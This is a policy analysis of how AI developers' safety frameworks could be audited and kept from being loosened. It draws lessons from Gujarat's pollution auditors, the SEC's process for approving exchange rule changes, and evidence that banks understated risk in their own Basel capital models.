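The auditor would give its report to the developer, which would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If the developer removed anything, it would have to send the Commerce Department the full report. The auditor would have a right of access to the records, systems and staff it reasonably needed, but the developer could forbid copying and note-taking or make the auditor work on its premises. These restrictions could prevent theft of a model's weights, but they would also make it harder for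 a second auditor to repeat the work, and repeat checks were part of what made the Gujarat auditors more honest.

### Licensed verifiers

The bill is stricter about the independent verification organisations (IVOs) that would review adequacy than about compliance auditors. To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its tests, its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Commerce Department would have to find every part of the plan adequate.

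The IVO would send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. The report would have to describe any material limit on the IVO's access. If new information undermined an earlier favourable report, the IVO would have seven days to submit another. The department could also order a fresh assessment to see whether it reproduces an IVO's findings, similar to Gujarat's repeat checks. But the bill doesn't require these repeat assessments or say that officials should choose them at random.

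The department would have to revoke a licence if the IVO:

- gave a materially misleading plan, or departed from its plan in a way that seriously weakened its work
- lost its independence from the AI industry
- used methods that new technology had made obsolete
- failed to meet its other duties under the bill
- verified models whose risks turned out to be unacceptable

In the last case, an IVO could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out. This gives the IVO a reason to report weaknesses, but it could also encourage defensive reports that list many possible problems without showing which ones matter.

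The developer would still choose and pay the IVO. The bill leaves the detailed rules on conflicts of interest to later regulations, so the department could add a revenue cap or compulsory rotation. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are.

A licensed IVO would be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, a small organisation might refuse work that could bankrupt it. But the immunity would also cover ordinary carelessness, so an IVO's incentive to be careful would have to come mainly from the threat of losing its licence.

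According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, Trahan's November revision would extend auditing to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. An auditor can't judge this by testing a released model and would need access to the developer's internal research. ARI suggests figures an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous research and the share of AI output that a person examines.

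### Keeping adequacy review in government

ARI's blueprint would let private verifiers check whether developers comply with their frameworks, but never whether the frameworks are good enough. It treats deciding whether a framework is good enough as a policy decision because that judgment influences the next set of government standards. Private verifiers would take on compliance checks only as the market for their services developed.

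| Phase | Who examines each developer's compliance |
|---|---|
| 1 | Government examiners only |
| 2 | Government examiners and one accredited IVO that the developer chooses |
| 3 | One accredited IVO that the developer chooses and another that the government assigns |

The arrangement would apply separately to each of five risk areas, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. An area would move to the next phase only after an official certified that it had enough qualified verifiers. The government would still carry out some examinations in every area, so that its staff kept their skills and could reproduce an IVO's work.

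Having two verifiers examine the same subject could expose a lenient one. Suppose the verifier chosen by the developer reports that safeguards fail on 1 per cent of dangerous requests, and the one chosen by the government reports 4 per cent. Under ARI's plan, the gap would prompt a review, and a verifier that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. The method works less well if both verifiers use the same poor test.

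ARI would also adopt Gujarat's central payment, with developers paying fees into a fund that the regulator runs and uses to pay verifiers. It would cap the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from one developer, rotate verifiers and government examiners, and restrict both groups' ability to take jobs with developers they had examined. ARI accepts limited protection from lawsuits while government examiners cover the same area, but would reduce it once the public depended mainly on private verifiers.

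The plan needs a lot of people, since a full round with eight developers, five areas and two examiners per area would take 80 examinations. ARI doesn't assume that a private market on this scale will ever exist, and its blueprint could stay in phase 1 permanently. MeriTalk reported that Representative Gottheimer, who wants the National Security Agency to review models before release, told a November event that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Phase 1 avoids that problem only if the government hires enough examiners itself.

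### Auditors under the White House accord

The accord leaves nearly every choice about auditors to the companies. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no qualifications, independence standards or testing methods for auditors, gives the government no role in selecting them, and doesn't require companies to publish the audit reports. Sending the reports to a board committee could still help, because directors who receive a written warning can't easily claim later that nobody told them.

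On 3 December the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They set no date for finishing an audit. An auditor could therefore start a month before the company has decided what to audit against. The company could also look at the auditor's early findings and then write a standard that it already meets.

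The board committees may have little to review at first. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have the committees meet by 31 January, the day the standards are due.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways. One advantage is speed, since its auditors should start work a year before those in Illinois. Lawmakers could learn from the auditors' experience if the companies let outsiders see it.

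### Whether verifiers should compete

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act expect competition to improve auditing. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, agrees with King that competing verifiers can keep up with AI better than fixed rules can. For example, a verifier that found a better way to detect deception in models could use it immediately instead of waiting for a new regulation.

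The usual objection to outside auditors is that developers will choose lenient ones. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), written by an auditor, argues that careful auditors need protection from being undercut by careless ones. A thorough audit costs more and is more likely to find problems, so a developer has two reasons to choose a less thorough one.

Suppose a developer pays a verifier $20 million a year. A strict report would raise the verifier's chance of losing the developer as a client by 30 percentage points, while a lenient one would raise its chance of losing its licence, worth $100 million, by 2 percentage points.

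Expected cost of being strict: 0.3 × $20 million = $6 million

Expected cost of being lenient: 0.02 × $100 million = $2 million

The verifier does better by being lenient. To change this, the regulator would have to ensure that leniency raises the verifier's chance of losing its licence by more than 6 percentage points, or make it harder for the developer to drop the verifier. Frequent repeat checks could raise that chance substantially, whereas waiting for a catastrophe to reveal bad work would add little because catastrophes are rare.

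The Gujarat results support the sceptics. Auditors there competed for plants' business, and they gave clean reports to most of the plants that broke the particulate limit. However, those auditors had faced little checking, and American IVOs would have more to lose.

Competition among verifiers could work better if they had to win the regulator's approval instead of the developer's. The regulator could assign the work, pay for it from a central fund, and give more assignments to verifiers whose findings held up when others repeated the tests. A verifier with a better method would then gain business by finding problems its rivals had missed.

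## Controlling changes to an approved plan

Even an honest auditor can only compare a developer's conduct with the framework in force at the time. If a developer can rewrite its framework freely, it can accept a strict rule to win approval, then loosen that rule when a new model would violate it.

### Why the power to amend matters

Suppose a framework requires a three-month delay for any model that crosses a danger threshold. At $50 million a month in sales, the delay would cost the developer $150 million. The developer thinks its next model has a one in five chance of crossing the threshold.

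Expected cost if the rule is fixed: 0.2 × $150 million = $30 million

Expected cost if the developer can drop the rule for $5 million in bad publicity: 0.2 × $5 million = $1 million

A developer that would fight a fixed rule can easily accept one it can later drop. It may even intend to keep its promise, and change its mind only when it has to pay the $150 million. The official approving the first draft can't tell whether the developer intends to keep the promise.

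Small changes can add up to a large one. If a framework lets safeguards fail on up to 1 per cent of dangerous requests, and each of ten revisions raises the limit by a tenth, the limit ends up at 2.6 per cent. Each revision looks minor compared with the version before it, so a reviewer should also compare each new version with the first one approved.

| Procedure | When a change takes effect | What outsiders can do |
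|---|---|---|
| Free amendment with later notice | Immediately | Object afterwards |
| Publication with a justification | Immediately | Object afterwards, knowing the company's reasons |
| Prior approval | When the regulator agrees or misses its deadline | Comment first; the regulator can refuse |
| Floor | Immediately, if the new text stays above the floor | Challenge a change that goes below it |

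Under prior approval, the old framework stays in force if the regulator rejects a change, so a regulator that is satisfied with it can safely refuse a weaker one, as FERC can. A floor can be combined with any of the other procedures.

### What the AI laws require

The table compares California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) and the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act. None of them lets an official block a change in advance.

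| | California SB 53 | EU Code | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least every 12 months once a model is on the market | At least once a year |
| Changes the developer must explain | A "material modification" | Any update | A "material modification" |
| What it must provide | The new text and a justification, in public | A changelog, version number and date, with the unredacted text for the AI Office | A justification, in public |
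| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days after confirming the update | 30 days |
| Who decides what is material | The developer, subject to the courts | No one has to | The developer, using criteria set by the Under Secretary for AI Security |

SB 53 doesn't define a material modification. A developer that considers a change minor can keep its reasons private, and the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the change was material. The 30-day deadline for disclosing a material modification starts when the developer changes its framework, even if its models became more dangerous months earlier. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) describes a broader duty to update the framework within 30 days of any material change.

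The justification doesn't have to be good. A developer could justify dropping a rule by writing that its competitors don't have one like it. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which should rule out an invented reason. But it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

The deadline also leaves a gap, because the section on modifications doesn't specify which version binds the developer between making a change and publishing it. A developer could raise a threshold on 1 March, release a model under the new threshold on 2 March, and publish the new text and the reasons for it on 31 March. A legislature could close the gap by making changes take effect only on publication.

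The EU Code requires a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated" for every update, which avoids arguments about which changes are material. Developers must also reassess a framework early if they have reasonable grounds to believe that its adequacy, or their adherence to it, has been or will be "materially undermined". A serious incident at another company with a similar model can be enough to require this. An updated framework must be "at least state-of-the-art", which is a loose minimum standard. The AI Office may still not see an update until after a release. The Code requires a developer to confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, but doesn't clearly apply that interval to later updates.

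The FRONTIER Act defines a material modification as "a significant change to such framework", including a significant change in how the developer assesses or reduces catastrophic risk. The Under Secretary's criteria would make this definition clearer than California's law, but the developer would still decide whether its own changes meet them.

The bill's independent verifiers might catch a bad amendment late, because a developer could loosen its framework just after a favourable six-monthly report. An amended framework would probably count as new information that can require an early follow-up report, but the bill could easily make this explicit.

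### How American stock exchanges change their rules

American stock exchanges write their own rules, and FINRA writes rules for brokers. Section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act requires both to file every rule change with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The time limits below come from the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, and the practical details come from the SEC's *Supporting Statement* on the filing form.

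Suppose an exchange wants to relax its requirements for listed companies. The days run from the publication of the SEC's notice.

1. The exchange files the change, explains its purpose and its effect on competition, and posts it on its own website within two business days.
2. The SEC publishes a notice and usually gives the public 21 days to comment. If the SEC takes more than 15 days to send the notice for publication, the clock starts from the exchange's own posting, so the SEC can't gain time by holding the notice back.
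3. From day 30 the SEC can approve the change. It can act earlier only if it publishes a good reason.
4. By day 45 the SEC must approve the change, refuse it or open formal proceedings. It can extend this to day 90 if it publishes its reasons or the exchange agrees.
5. In formal proceedings, the SEC explains why it might refuse and offers a hearing. It must decide by day 180, or by day 240 with another extension.
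6. If the SEC misses the deadline at either stage, the change takes effect by deemed approval.

The longest route gives the SEC about eight months to decide. *SEC Extends Deadline on Skipping Shareholder Meetings for Funds* reports that in late 2025 the agency took more time to consider a New York Stock Exchange proposal to let certain closed-end funds stop holding annual shareholder meetings. The proposal resembles a developer's request to drop a safeguard, because the funds would save money and their shareholders would lose a regular chance to question the managers.

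The SEC must refuse an exchange's rule change unless it finds that the change is consistent with the Securities Exchange Act. Deemed approval removes this protection. The SEC's *Notice of Deemed Approval of Various Proposed Rule Changes* covers 14 exchanges. The approvals took effect in October and November 2025, according to Learn Laws' *SEC Deems Approved Rule Changes from Multiple Exchanges on Colocation Services* (2025). They included changes to services for traders who keep their computers next to the exchange's, and permission to list options on some commodity funds.

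A government shutdown had begun on 1 October, which probably explains why the SEC missed the dates. An AI developer could file a weaker framework when it expected a shutdown. A legislature could prevent this by pausing the review deadline while the regulator has no budget.

### Changes that take effect at once

Exchanges can put some rule changes into effect on the day they file them. The law allows this for interpretations of an existing rule, fees, and matters of internal administration, and the SEC can add other categories. The exchange itself chooses which category to file a change under. The SEC then has 60 days to suspend the change, and if it does, it must open proceedings to decide whether to approve the change. A suspension doesn't undo anything that happened while the change was in force.

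These changes are often routine. Notices from the SEC (2026) on 13 April 2026 covered three that had taken effect on filing. Two exchanges, ISE and GEMX, revised how they review professional orders, and a third clarified its wording about the trading floor.

Fees cause more trouble because an exchange's customers often can't get its data elsewhere. In 2021 the exchange operator MIAX used the fast route to introduce charges for a data feed, and the SEC (2021) suspended them. Under Section 19(b), an exchange can withdraw a suspended fee and file a slightly different one, which would again take effect at once. An AI law with a fast route should require prior approval for any second attempt at a suspended change.

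The SEC has moved the boundary between the two routes in both directions. SEC (2008) describes a 2001 proposal to let most trading rules take effect on filing, except those that would fundamentally change the structure of the market. An earlier reform had sped up the launch of new derivatives so that exchanges could compete with foreign and private markets. AI developers would make the same argument about foreign competitors. In 2020, by contrast, *Rescission of Effective-Upon-Filing Procedure for NMS Plan Fee Amendments* abolished the fast route for fee changes under the plans that exchanges run jointly.

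Thirty-six exchanges and similar bodies filed 1,719 rule changes in 2024. The SEC classes about 137 of them, or 8 per cent, as novel or complex, but its total doesn't separate the filings that needed approval from those that took effect immediately. The numbers of withdrawn and refused filings are unreliable, because the SEC's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) gives 590 and 5 in its main calculation but 274 and 20 in its footnotes.

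| | Main calculation | Footnotes |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn | 590 (34%) | 274 (16%) |
| Refused | 5 (0.3%) | 20 (1.2%) |

On either count, the SEC refused very few changes and exchanges withdrew many more. Some exchanges probably withdrew their changes after SEC staff warned them of a refusal. Others may have corrected a mistake and filed again. The low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that the SEC approves whatever it receives.

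### Which changes to a framework need approval

An AI regulator would have far fewer filings, perhaps 48 a year from twelve developers, so it could examine every change that might increase the danger. Whether a change needs approval should depend more on whether it loosens or tightens the plan than on its size. A developer should be able to add a test or lower a permitted failure rate immediately. It should wait for approval before raising a threshold, removing a risk from the plan or giving executives more discretion, even if the change is a single word.

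Some changes are hard to classify as tightening or loosening. A new test may be harder in one way and easier in another, and a developer could hide a weaker clause in a long revision that mostly tightens the framework. The regulator could require separate filings for unrelated changes and treat doubtful ones as loosening. A developer can also loosen a framework by reinterpreting it without changing the text. Exchanges have to file interpretations of their rules, which is a useful precedent.

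In an emergency, an exchange can change a rule immediately to protect investors and file the paperwork afterwards. Developers would need the same freedom to tighten a safeguard.

### How developers have revised their frameworks

| Revision | Old duty | New duty | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Measure how well models can persuade people | Persuasion no longer among the tracked risks | A day before the release of o3 and o4-mini |
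| Anthropic, May 2025 | Protect model weights from theft by employees | Same, except for employees with access to the systems that process the weights | About a week before the release of Claude Opus 4 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No threshold for harmful manipulation | A threshold for harmful manipulation | Two months before the release of Gemini 3 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Put the required safeguards in place or pause | No promise to pause alone | Less than two months after SB 53 took effect |

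OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for users and research outside the framework. A rule for users can stop some abuse, but it doesn't make the company test its own models before release. OpenAI later included manipulation again in the document it wrote for the EU Code. Google DeepMind added its manipulation threshold two months after the final Code listed manipulation as a compulsory risk. Legal minimums may therefore have had some effect on which risks companies cover.

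In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its promise to protect models from theft, excluding theft by some employees, and called the change minor. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the company had weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it, and that outsiders couldn't tell how many employees the exception covered. Anthropic had promised the fuller protection until the first model that needed it was nearly ready, though it could reasonably argue that no company can yet stop every trusted engineer from stealing a model.

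Timing alone is weak evidence of a motive. If a company releases a model every two months, a revision made on a random date has about a 13 per cent chance of falling in the eight days before a release. The content of the change is better evidence. Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under the security standard it had just narrowed. No similar evidence suggests that OpenAI's new models would have failed a persuasion test.

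The February 2026 revision went furthest. Under the old policy, Anthropic would pause if a model reached a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. The new version relies more on published risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

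In July 2024 two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power wouldn't tolerate the cost. Gallagher accepts that competition put Anthropic under pressure, but concludes that every developer should face the same rules. Kaplan's explanation supports that conclusion, since a rule that also bound Anthropic's competitors would remove his main reason for dropping it.

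SB 53 was in force by then, but its rule on modifications probably didn't apply to the pause commitment, which was in Anthropic's voluntary policy, not its compliance framework. The company published its reasons anyway, so a duty to justify the change would have made little difference. A law could cover every safety policy a developer publishes, though developers might respond by publishing fewer commitments.

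Prior approval would have had more effect. The SEC normally can't approve a stock exchange's proposed change before day 30. On that timetable, approval of Anthropic's May 2025 amendment would have come too late for Claude Opus 4. The company would have had to meet the old standard, delay the model or persuade the regulator that the case was urgent.

### A floor that can only rise

Under ARI's proposed federal minimum, advances in safety research could let developers relax a technical requirement, but the public would never face "lower safety margins than those set in the previous cycle". Regulators also couldn't remove any of the five risk areas that Congress had written into the statute. Harmful manipulation is one of them, so a developer couldn't drop it from its framework as OpenAI dropped persuasion. The whole plan, including the minimum, would expire after nine years unless Congress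 renewed it.

The main objection to a rule against removing any safeguard is that better science can make a less burdensome measure just as safe. Suppose a developer uses a slow filter that lets through 1 per cent of dangerous requests and blocks many legitimate questions from biologists. A new filter costs a tenth as much, blocks fewer of those questions and lets through 0.5 per cent of dangerous requests. The rule would force the developer to keep the worse filter.

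A floor on the safety margin avoids this problem because it limits the remaining danger, however the developer achieves it. For weapons misuse, the danger could be estimated as follows:

expected attacks = dangerous requests × share that get through × chance that an answer leads to an attack

With 10,000 dangerous requests a year and invented figures for the rest, the results are:

| | Share that get through | Chance that an answer leads to an attack | Expected attacks a year |
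|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old filter | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0010 |
| Old model, new filter | 0.5% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0005 |
| Stronger model, new filter | 0.5% | 3 in 100,000 | 0.0015 |

The developer could change the filter on the old model, because that would halve the danger. It couldn't release the stronger model with the same filter, because the danger would be 50 per cent higher than at the start. A minimum margin can therefore require stronger safeguards even when the developer hasn't weakened any.

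The EU Code similarly recognises developers who can show "equal or superior safety or security outcomes through alternative means" at lower cost. But in many cases it calls for methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

A safety margin is much harder to check than a safeguard. An inspector can see whether a filter is running, but nobody can measure precisely how often an answer would lead to an attack. A developer could therefore justify a weaker filter by lowering its estimate of how often this happens. To prevent this, the regulator could require the developer to use the same assumptions for the old and new versions of the plan, and could review any change to those assumptions separately.

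ARI's proposal also doesn't specify whether the floor is the level of danger the regulator accepted or the protection the public actually had. The difference matters when new evidence changes the estimate of the danger. Suppose the regulator accepted 0.001 expected attacks a year and later learned that the true figure had been 0.0001. Under the first definition, the developer could relax its safeguards until the figure rose to 0.001, but under the second it could not. The accepted level is easier to defend, provided that the developer must also strengthen its safeguards at once if the true figure turns out to be higher, such as 0.01.

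A floor could also discourage the kind of caution that Anthropic showed with Claude Opus 4. A company that expected to keep precautionary safeguards forever might wait for firmer evidence before adding them. A developer could instead register a safeguard as provisional and state in advance which test results would allow its removal. It would have to keep the safeguard until the regulator agreed that the model had produced those results.

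When a developer wants to replace a safety measure because the science has improved, it should first have to show that the new measure works as well as the old one. If the measure is a filter, the developer could run both versions and let the regulator compare them. This can take a lot of testing. If the old filter lets through 1 per cent of dangerous requests and the new one 0.5 per cent, the regulator would need about 3,700 dangerous test requests per filter to have a four in five chance of confirming the improvement, assuming it accepts a 5 per cent risk of finding an improvement when there is none.

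## Checking the firm's own risk measurements

A regulator can check one filter by running thousands of test requests through it, but it has to rely on the developer's figures for most of what the developer measures. Bank supervisors are in the same position. Since 2007, many large banks have calculated part of their own capital requirement, and economists have compared the banks' estimates with later defaults and trading losses. This makes bank capital the best-measured case of firms writing part of their own regulation. Capital rules are separate from the resolution plans that US regulators rejected in 2016.

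### How banks came to set their own risk weights

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have invested or left in the business. Losses use up capital before they reach depositors, so regulators require a minimum. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors that sets international standards, introduced risk weights in 1988 so that riskier loans would need more capital:

required capital = loans × risk weight × 8%

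The first accord had only a few risk weights, and all ordinary company loans got 100 per cent. A bank needed as much capital to lend to a solid manufacturer as to a struggling one, although the struggling one paid more interest. The second accord, Basel II, tried to fix this by letting a bank replace the standard weights with ones from its own models, once a supervisor had approved the models.

The Basel Committee kept control of the formula that turns a bank's estimates into a risk weight. The bank supplied the most important input, the probability that a borrower will default within a year. Under an advanced version, the bank also estimated how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted. In Germany, a supervisor would approve a model only after the bank showed that it had used the model internally for at least three years, and the bank then had to validate the model every year. Many banks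 ran more than 100 models with thousands of parameters.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion in loans.

| | Risk weight | Required capital |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weight | 50% | $4 billion |
| Bank's own estimate | 35% | $2.8 billion |
| Bank's own estimate, with a floor | 36.25% | $2.9 billion |

The last row applies an output floor, a later reform that stops the requirement from falling below 72.5 per cent of the standard amount. Without the floor, a bank with $4 billion of capital could make almost $143 billion of loans at its own estimate instead of $100 billion. If the loans are as safe as the bank estimates, Basel II is working as intended. If the bank has understated the risk, it has too little capital to absorb its losses.

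### Two estimates of the same borrower

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used central bank records of large loans from 2008 to 2012 to study the 45 German banks that adopted their own models. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time. During the changeover, a bank's capital requirement therefore depended on its own estimates for some loans and on standard weights for others, and the bank reported a default probability for both.

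| | Bank's estimate set the capital | Standard weight still applied |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Loans that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

These averages could mislead if the banks had moved different kinds of borrowers first. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at companies that borrowed from two of the banks in the same year, and compared the two banks' estimates of the chance that the same company would default, where only one bank's estimate affected its capital. The estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower.

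If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76 per cent. Most of the shortfall came from the quarter of loans that looked safest. The banks gave these loans an average default probability of 0.06 per cent, but 0.53 per cent defaulted. Under Basel's formula, a small reduction in the estimated default probability cuts required capital most for the safest borrowers.

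A bank that had misjudged the economy should have made the same mistake in both groups of loans. The banks also seem to have known the loans were risky, because they charged higher interest on the ones they reported as safer. The approved models were slightly better than the others at telling risky borrowers from safe ones. A model can therefore rank borrowers well and still understate how risky they all are.

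Behn and colleagues couldn't rule out a more innocent explanation. If three banks honestly estimate a company's chance of default at 1, 2 and 3 per cent, the most optimistic bank can offer the cheapest loan and win the business, so the records will contain too many low estimates even if nobody lied. That bank would still have too little capital, but a penalty for dishonesty wouldn't prevent this.

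Supervisors would have had trouble seeing the problem. The banks didn't lower their estimates for existing loans when a portfolio switched to the new system, so a supervisor who compared those estimates before and after approval would have found nothing wrong. The errors were larger for loans made in the year after Basel II took effect than for those made in the year before. Supervisors also examined the models one at a time and didn't see the interest rates.

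Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the risk estimates that banks in the United States made for large loans they had funded jointly. Fifteen banks gave these estimates, covering 14,870 loans, to a federal supervisory programme between 2010 and 2013. One bank's default probabilities were on average 25 per cent below the median for the same loans, and another's were 69 per cent above it.

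Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. Banks with a capital ratio one percentage point lower reported default probabilities 0.07 percentage points lower on average. Across whole portfolios, the gap in reported default probability between banks with low and high capital reached one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by about a third. The link was stronger for larger loans and for loans to private companies, where banks have more room for judgement because less public information exists.

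Plosser and Santos tested several other explanations:

- Poor modelling should produce estimates that are too high as well as too low, so it can't easily explain a consistent lean in one direction.
- A bank that is relaxed about risk might hold little capital and also report low estimates. But the link held when they compared each bank with itself over time.
- A choosy bank might join only those loans that it considers unusually safe. But the link also held for banks that had arranged the loan, which had other reasons to take part.

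The main weakness is that the study compared banks' estimates with the median, not with actual defaults, so a bank below the median could have been right. On one of the two measures of capital, the link was also statistically clear only for foreign banks. In a study for the Federal Reserve, Firestone and Rezende found that nine banks' default probabilities for shared loans differed substantially, but only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, connects such differences to banks' models and private information as well as their incentives.

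### What changed on approval

*The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) offers a wider but less precise comparison, covering 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. The average risk weight fell from 51.5 to 48.6 per cent when supervisors approved a bank's models. For the average bank, this raised the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets from 10.6 to 11.2 per cent without any new capital.

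Basel II was supposed to lower the weights on safe loans, so the fall doesn't prove manipulation. Mariathasan and Merrouche worked out what each possible explanation predicts.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Banks switched to safer loans | The fall disappears after allowing for the types of loan | Unclear on average, but the fall remained at banks with little capital |
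| Models measured risk better | Banks can hold less capital without becoming fragile | At approved banks with little capital that later failed, reported risk fell before the failure |
| Models contained honest mistakes | Bad loans increase; supervision makes little difference | Bad loans didn't increase at banks with little capital; weights fell less where outside audits were stronger |
| Banks chose assumptions to save capital | The fall is larger where capital is low and supervision weak | Both |

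The first test is the weakest because few banks published enough detail about their loans, which cut the sample to 148 observations. The evidence on bad loans is ambiguous too, since a bank that understates risk may also be slow to admit that a loan has gone bad. Mariathasan and Merrouche concluded that manipulation was the only explanation that fitted all their results, but they couldn't completely rule out the others. The average fall of about three percentage points probably includes some real improvement in measurement.

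Risk weights fell further in countries where one supervisor oversaw many banks with approved models. Overstretched supervisors may have missed more, although those countries differ in other ways too.

### Trading losses as a daily check

A bank knows each evening how much its traders have lost, whereas a loan can take years to go bad. Under the Basel rules, many banks calculate a value-at-risk figure, a loss that they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100. This figure sets the capital they need for trading. Supervisors then back-test the figure by counting breaches, the days on which the actual loss was larger.

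*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) reports these figures for 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate model should produce about 0.63 breaches. The average over the whole period was close to this, at 0.54, but banks had 0.09 breaches a quarter before 2007, 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards.

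Markets moved violently in the crisis, so even models built honestly would have failed. Begley and colleagues therefore compared banks within the same quarter and allowed for lasting differences between them. A bank whose equity fell by one standard deviation had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, more than twice the average of 0.54. Greater risk-taking alone can't explain this, because a bank that takes more risk and reports it honestly should still have a breach on only one day in 100. They estimated that a bank with this fall in equity was understating its trading risk by roughly 20 per cent.

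Some banks may have been badly prepared for the crisis, so that they lost capital and their models failed at the same time. To test this, Begley and colleagues used the rules for penalising breaches. A bank with up to four breaches in a year faces no penalty. At five, it comes under extra scrutiny and its capital requirement starts to rise. A bank near the limit has a reason to report cautiously, while one that expects to cross it anyway has less to lose from another breach. The quality of a bank's model shouldn't change suddenly at the limit, so a sudden change in reporting there would suggest that the bank was responding to the penalties.

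Banks likely to end up just above the limit averaged 2.48 breaches in the next quarter, compared with 0.50 for those just below. This suggests that incentives mattered. However, only 24 observations fell in the higher penalty zone, and banks with more past breaches may have had worse models. The link between low equity and breaches was also stronger above the limit, which is harder to explain by worse models alone.

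The banks could understate risk through their modelling choices, without inventing numbers. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported trading risk varied with choices such as how much past market data a bank used, and that banks with little equity chose less conservative methods. A supervisor could find each choice defensible and still approve a model that understated risk overall.

### Floors, common portfolios and back-tests

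The output floor limits how much a bank can gain from a low estimate, whatever its motive. In the $100 billion example, a bank whose loans deserve the standard weight would save $1.2 billion of capital without the floor by reporting 35 per cent. The floor reduces that saving by only $0.1 billion, but it also means that the bank gains nothing more by reporting 25 per cent.

A floor can require an honest bank whose loans deserve a risk weight of 25 per cent to hold capital as if they were riskier. Once the floor applies, replacing a risky loan with a safer one may no longer reduce the requirement, which brings back some of the problem that Basel II was meant to solve. *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* gave an earlier projection that the floor would affect almost a quarter of banks by 2028, up from 6 per cent at the end of 2021.

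Benchmarking compares banks' estimates for the same loans. Britain's financial regulator asked banks in 2009 to apply their models to a common portfolio and got a wide range of capital requirements. The American programme that Plosser and Santos used makes the same comparison on real loans, so a bank can't give cautious answers in an exercise and optimistic ones in its business. Benchmarking can show which bank's estimates differ from the others', but it can't detect a mistake that every bank makes. Plosser and Santos warn that banks expecting the comparison may report what they think the others will report.

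Back-testing is the only one of these remedies that uses actual results. If daily trading results follow a normal distribution, a bank that understates its risk by 20 per cent will have about eight breaches in 250 trading days instead of two or three, and only about a one in ten chance of staying within the limit of four. Loans are much harder to check. If a model covers 200 of the safest German loans and their true default rate is 0.53 per cent, the chance of a year with no defaults is still about 35 per cent, so a bank reporting a rate of 0.06 per cent could easily look accurate.

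Banks can also weaken a back-test by adding other income to the trading results it uses. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks included fees and commissions. If a bank sets its limit at $10 million, loses $12 million on its trades and earns $5 million in fees, it can record a loss of $7 million and no breach. Because the penalty comes late, a bank short of capital can also understate its risk now and take the penalty when capital is easier to raise. Tighter rules don't always help. Sizova found that after a US rule change meant to capture trading risk better, banks reported lower risk and understated it more often.

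Regulators have adopted these remedies unevenly. The Basel Committee's members already back-test trading models, and in 2017 the European Central Bank began reviewing banks' internal models, with about 100 staff and more than 200 on-site examinations. The output floor belongs to the final part of Basel III, the accord that followed the financial crisis. That part was due to start in January 2022, but regulators postponed it to January 2023 because of the pandemic, with five years to phase in the floor, according to JD Supra's *Prudential Regulation in 2026*.

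The Basel Committee (2025) reported that the floor was in effect in around 80 per cent of its members' jurisdictions. That figure overstates how complete the reform is, because a floor can be in effect long before it reaches its full level. Only about a third of jurisdictions had fully implemented all the revised standards by the end of September 2025, according to *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*. Britain postponed implementation by a year to January 2027 while it waited to see what the United States would do.

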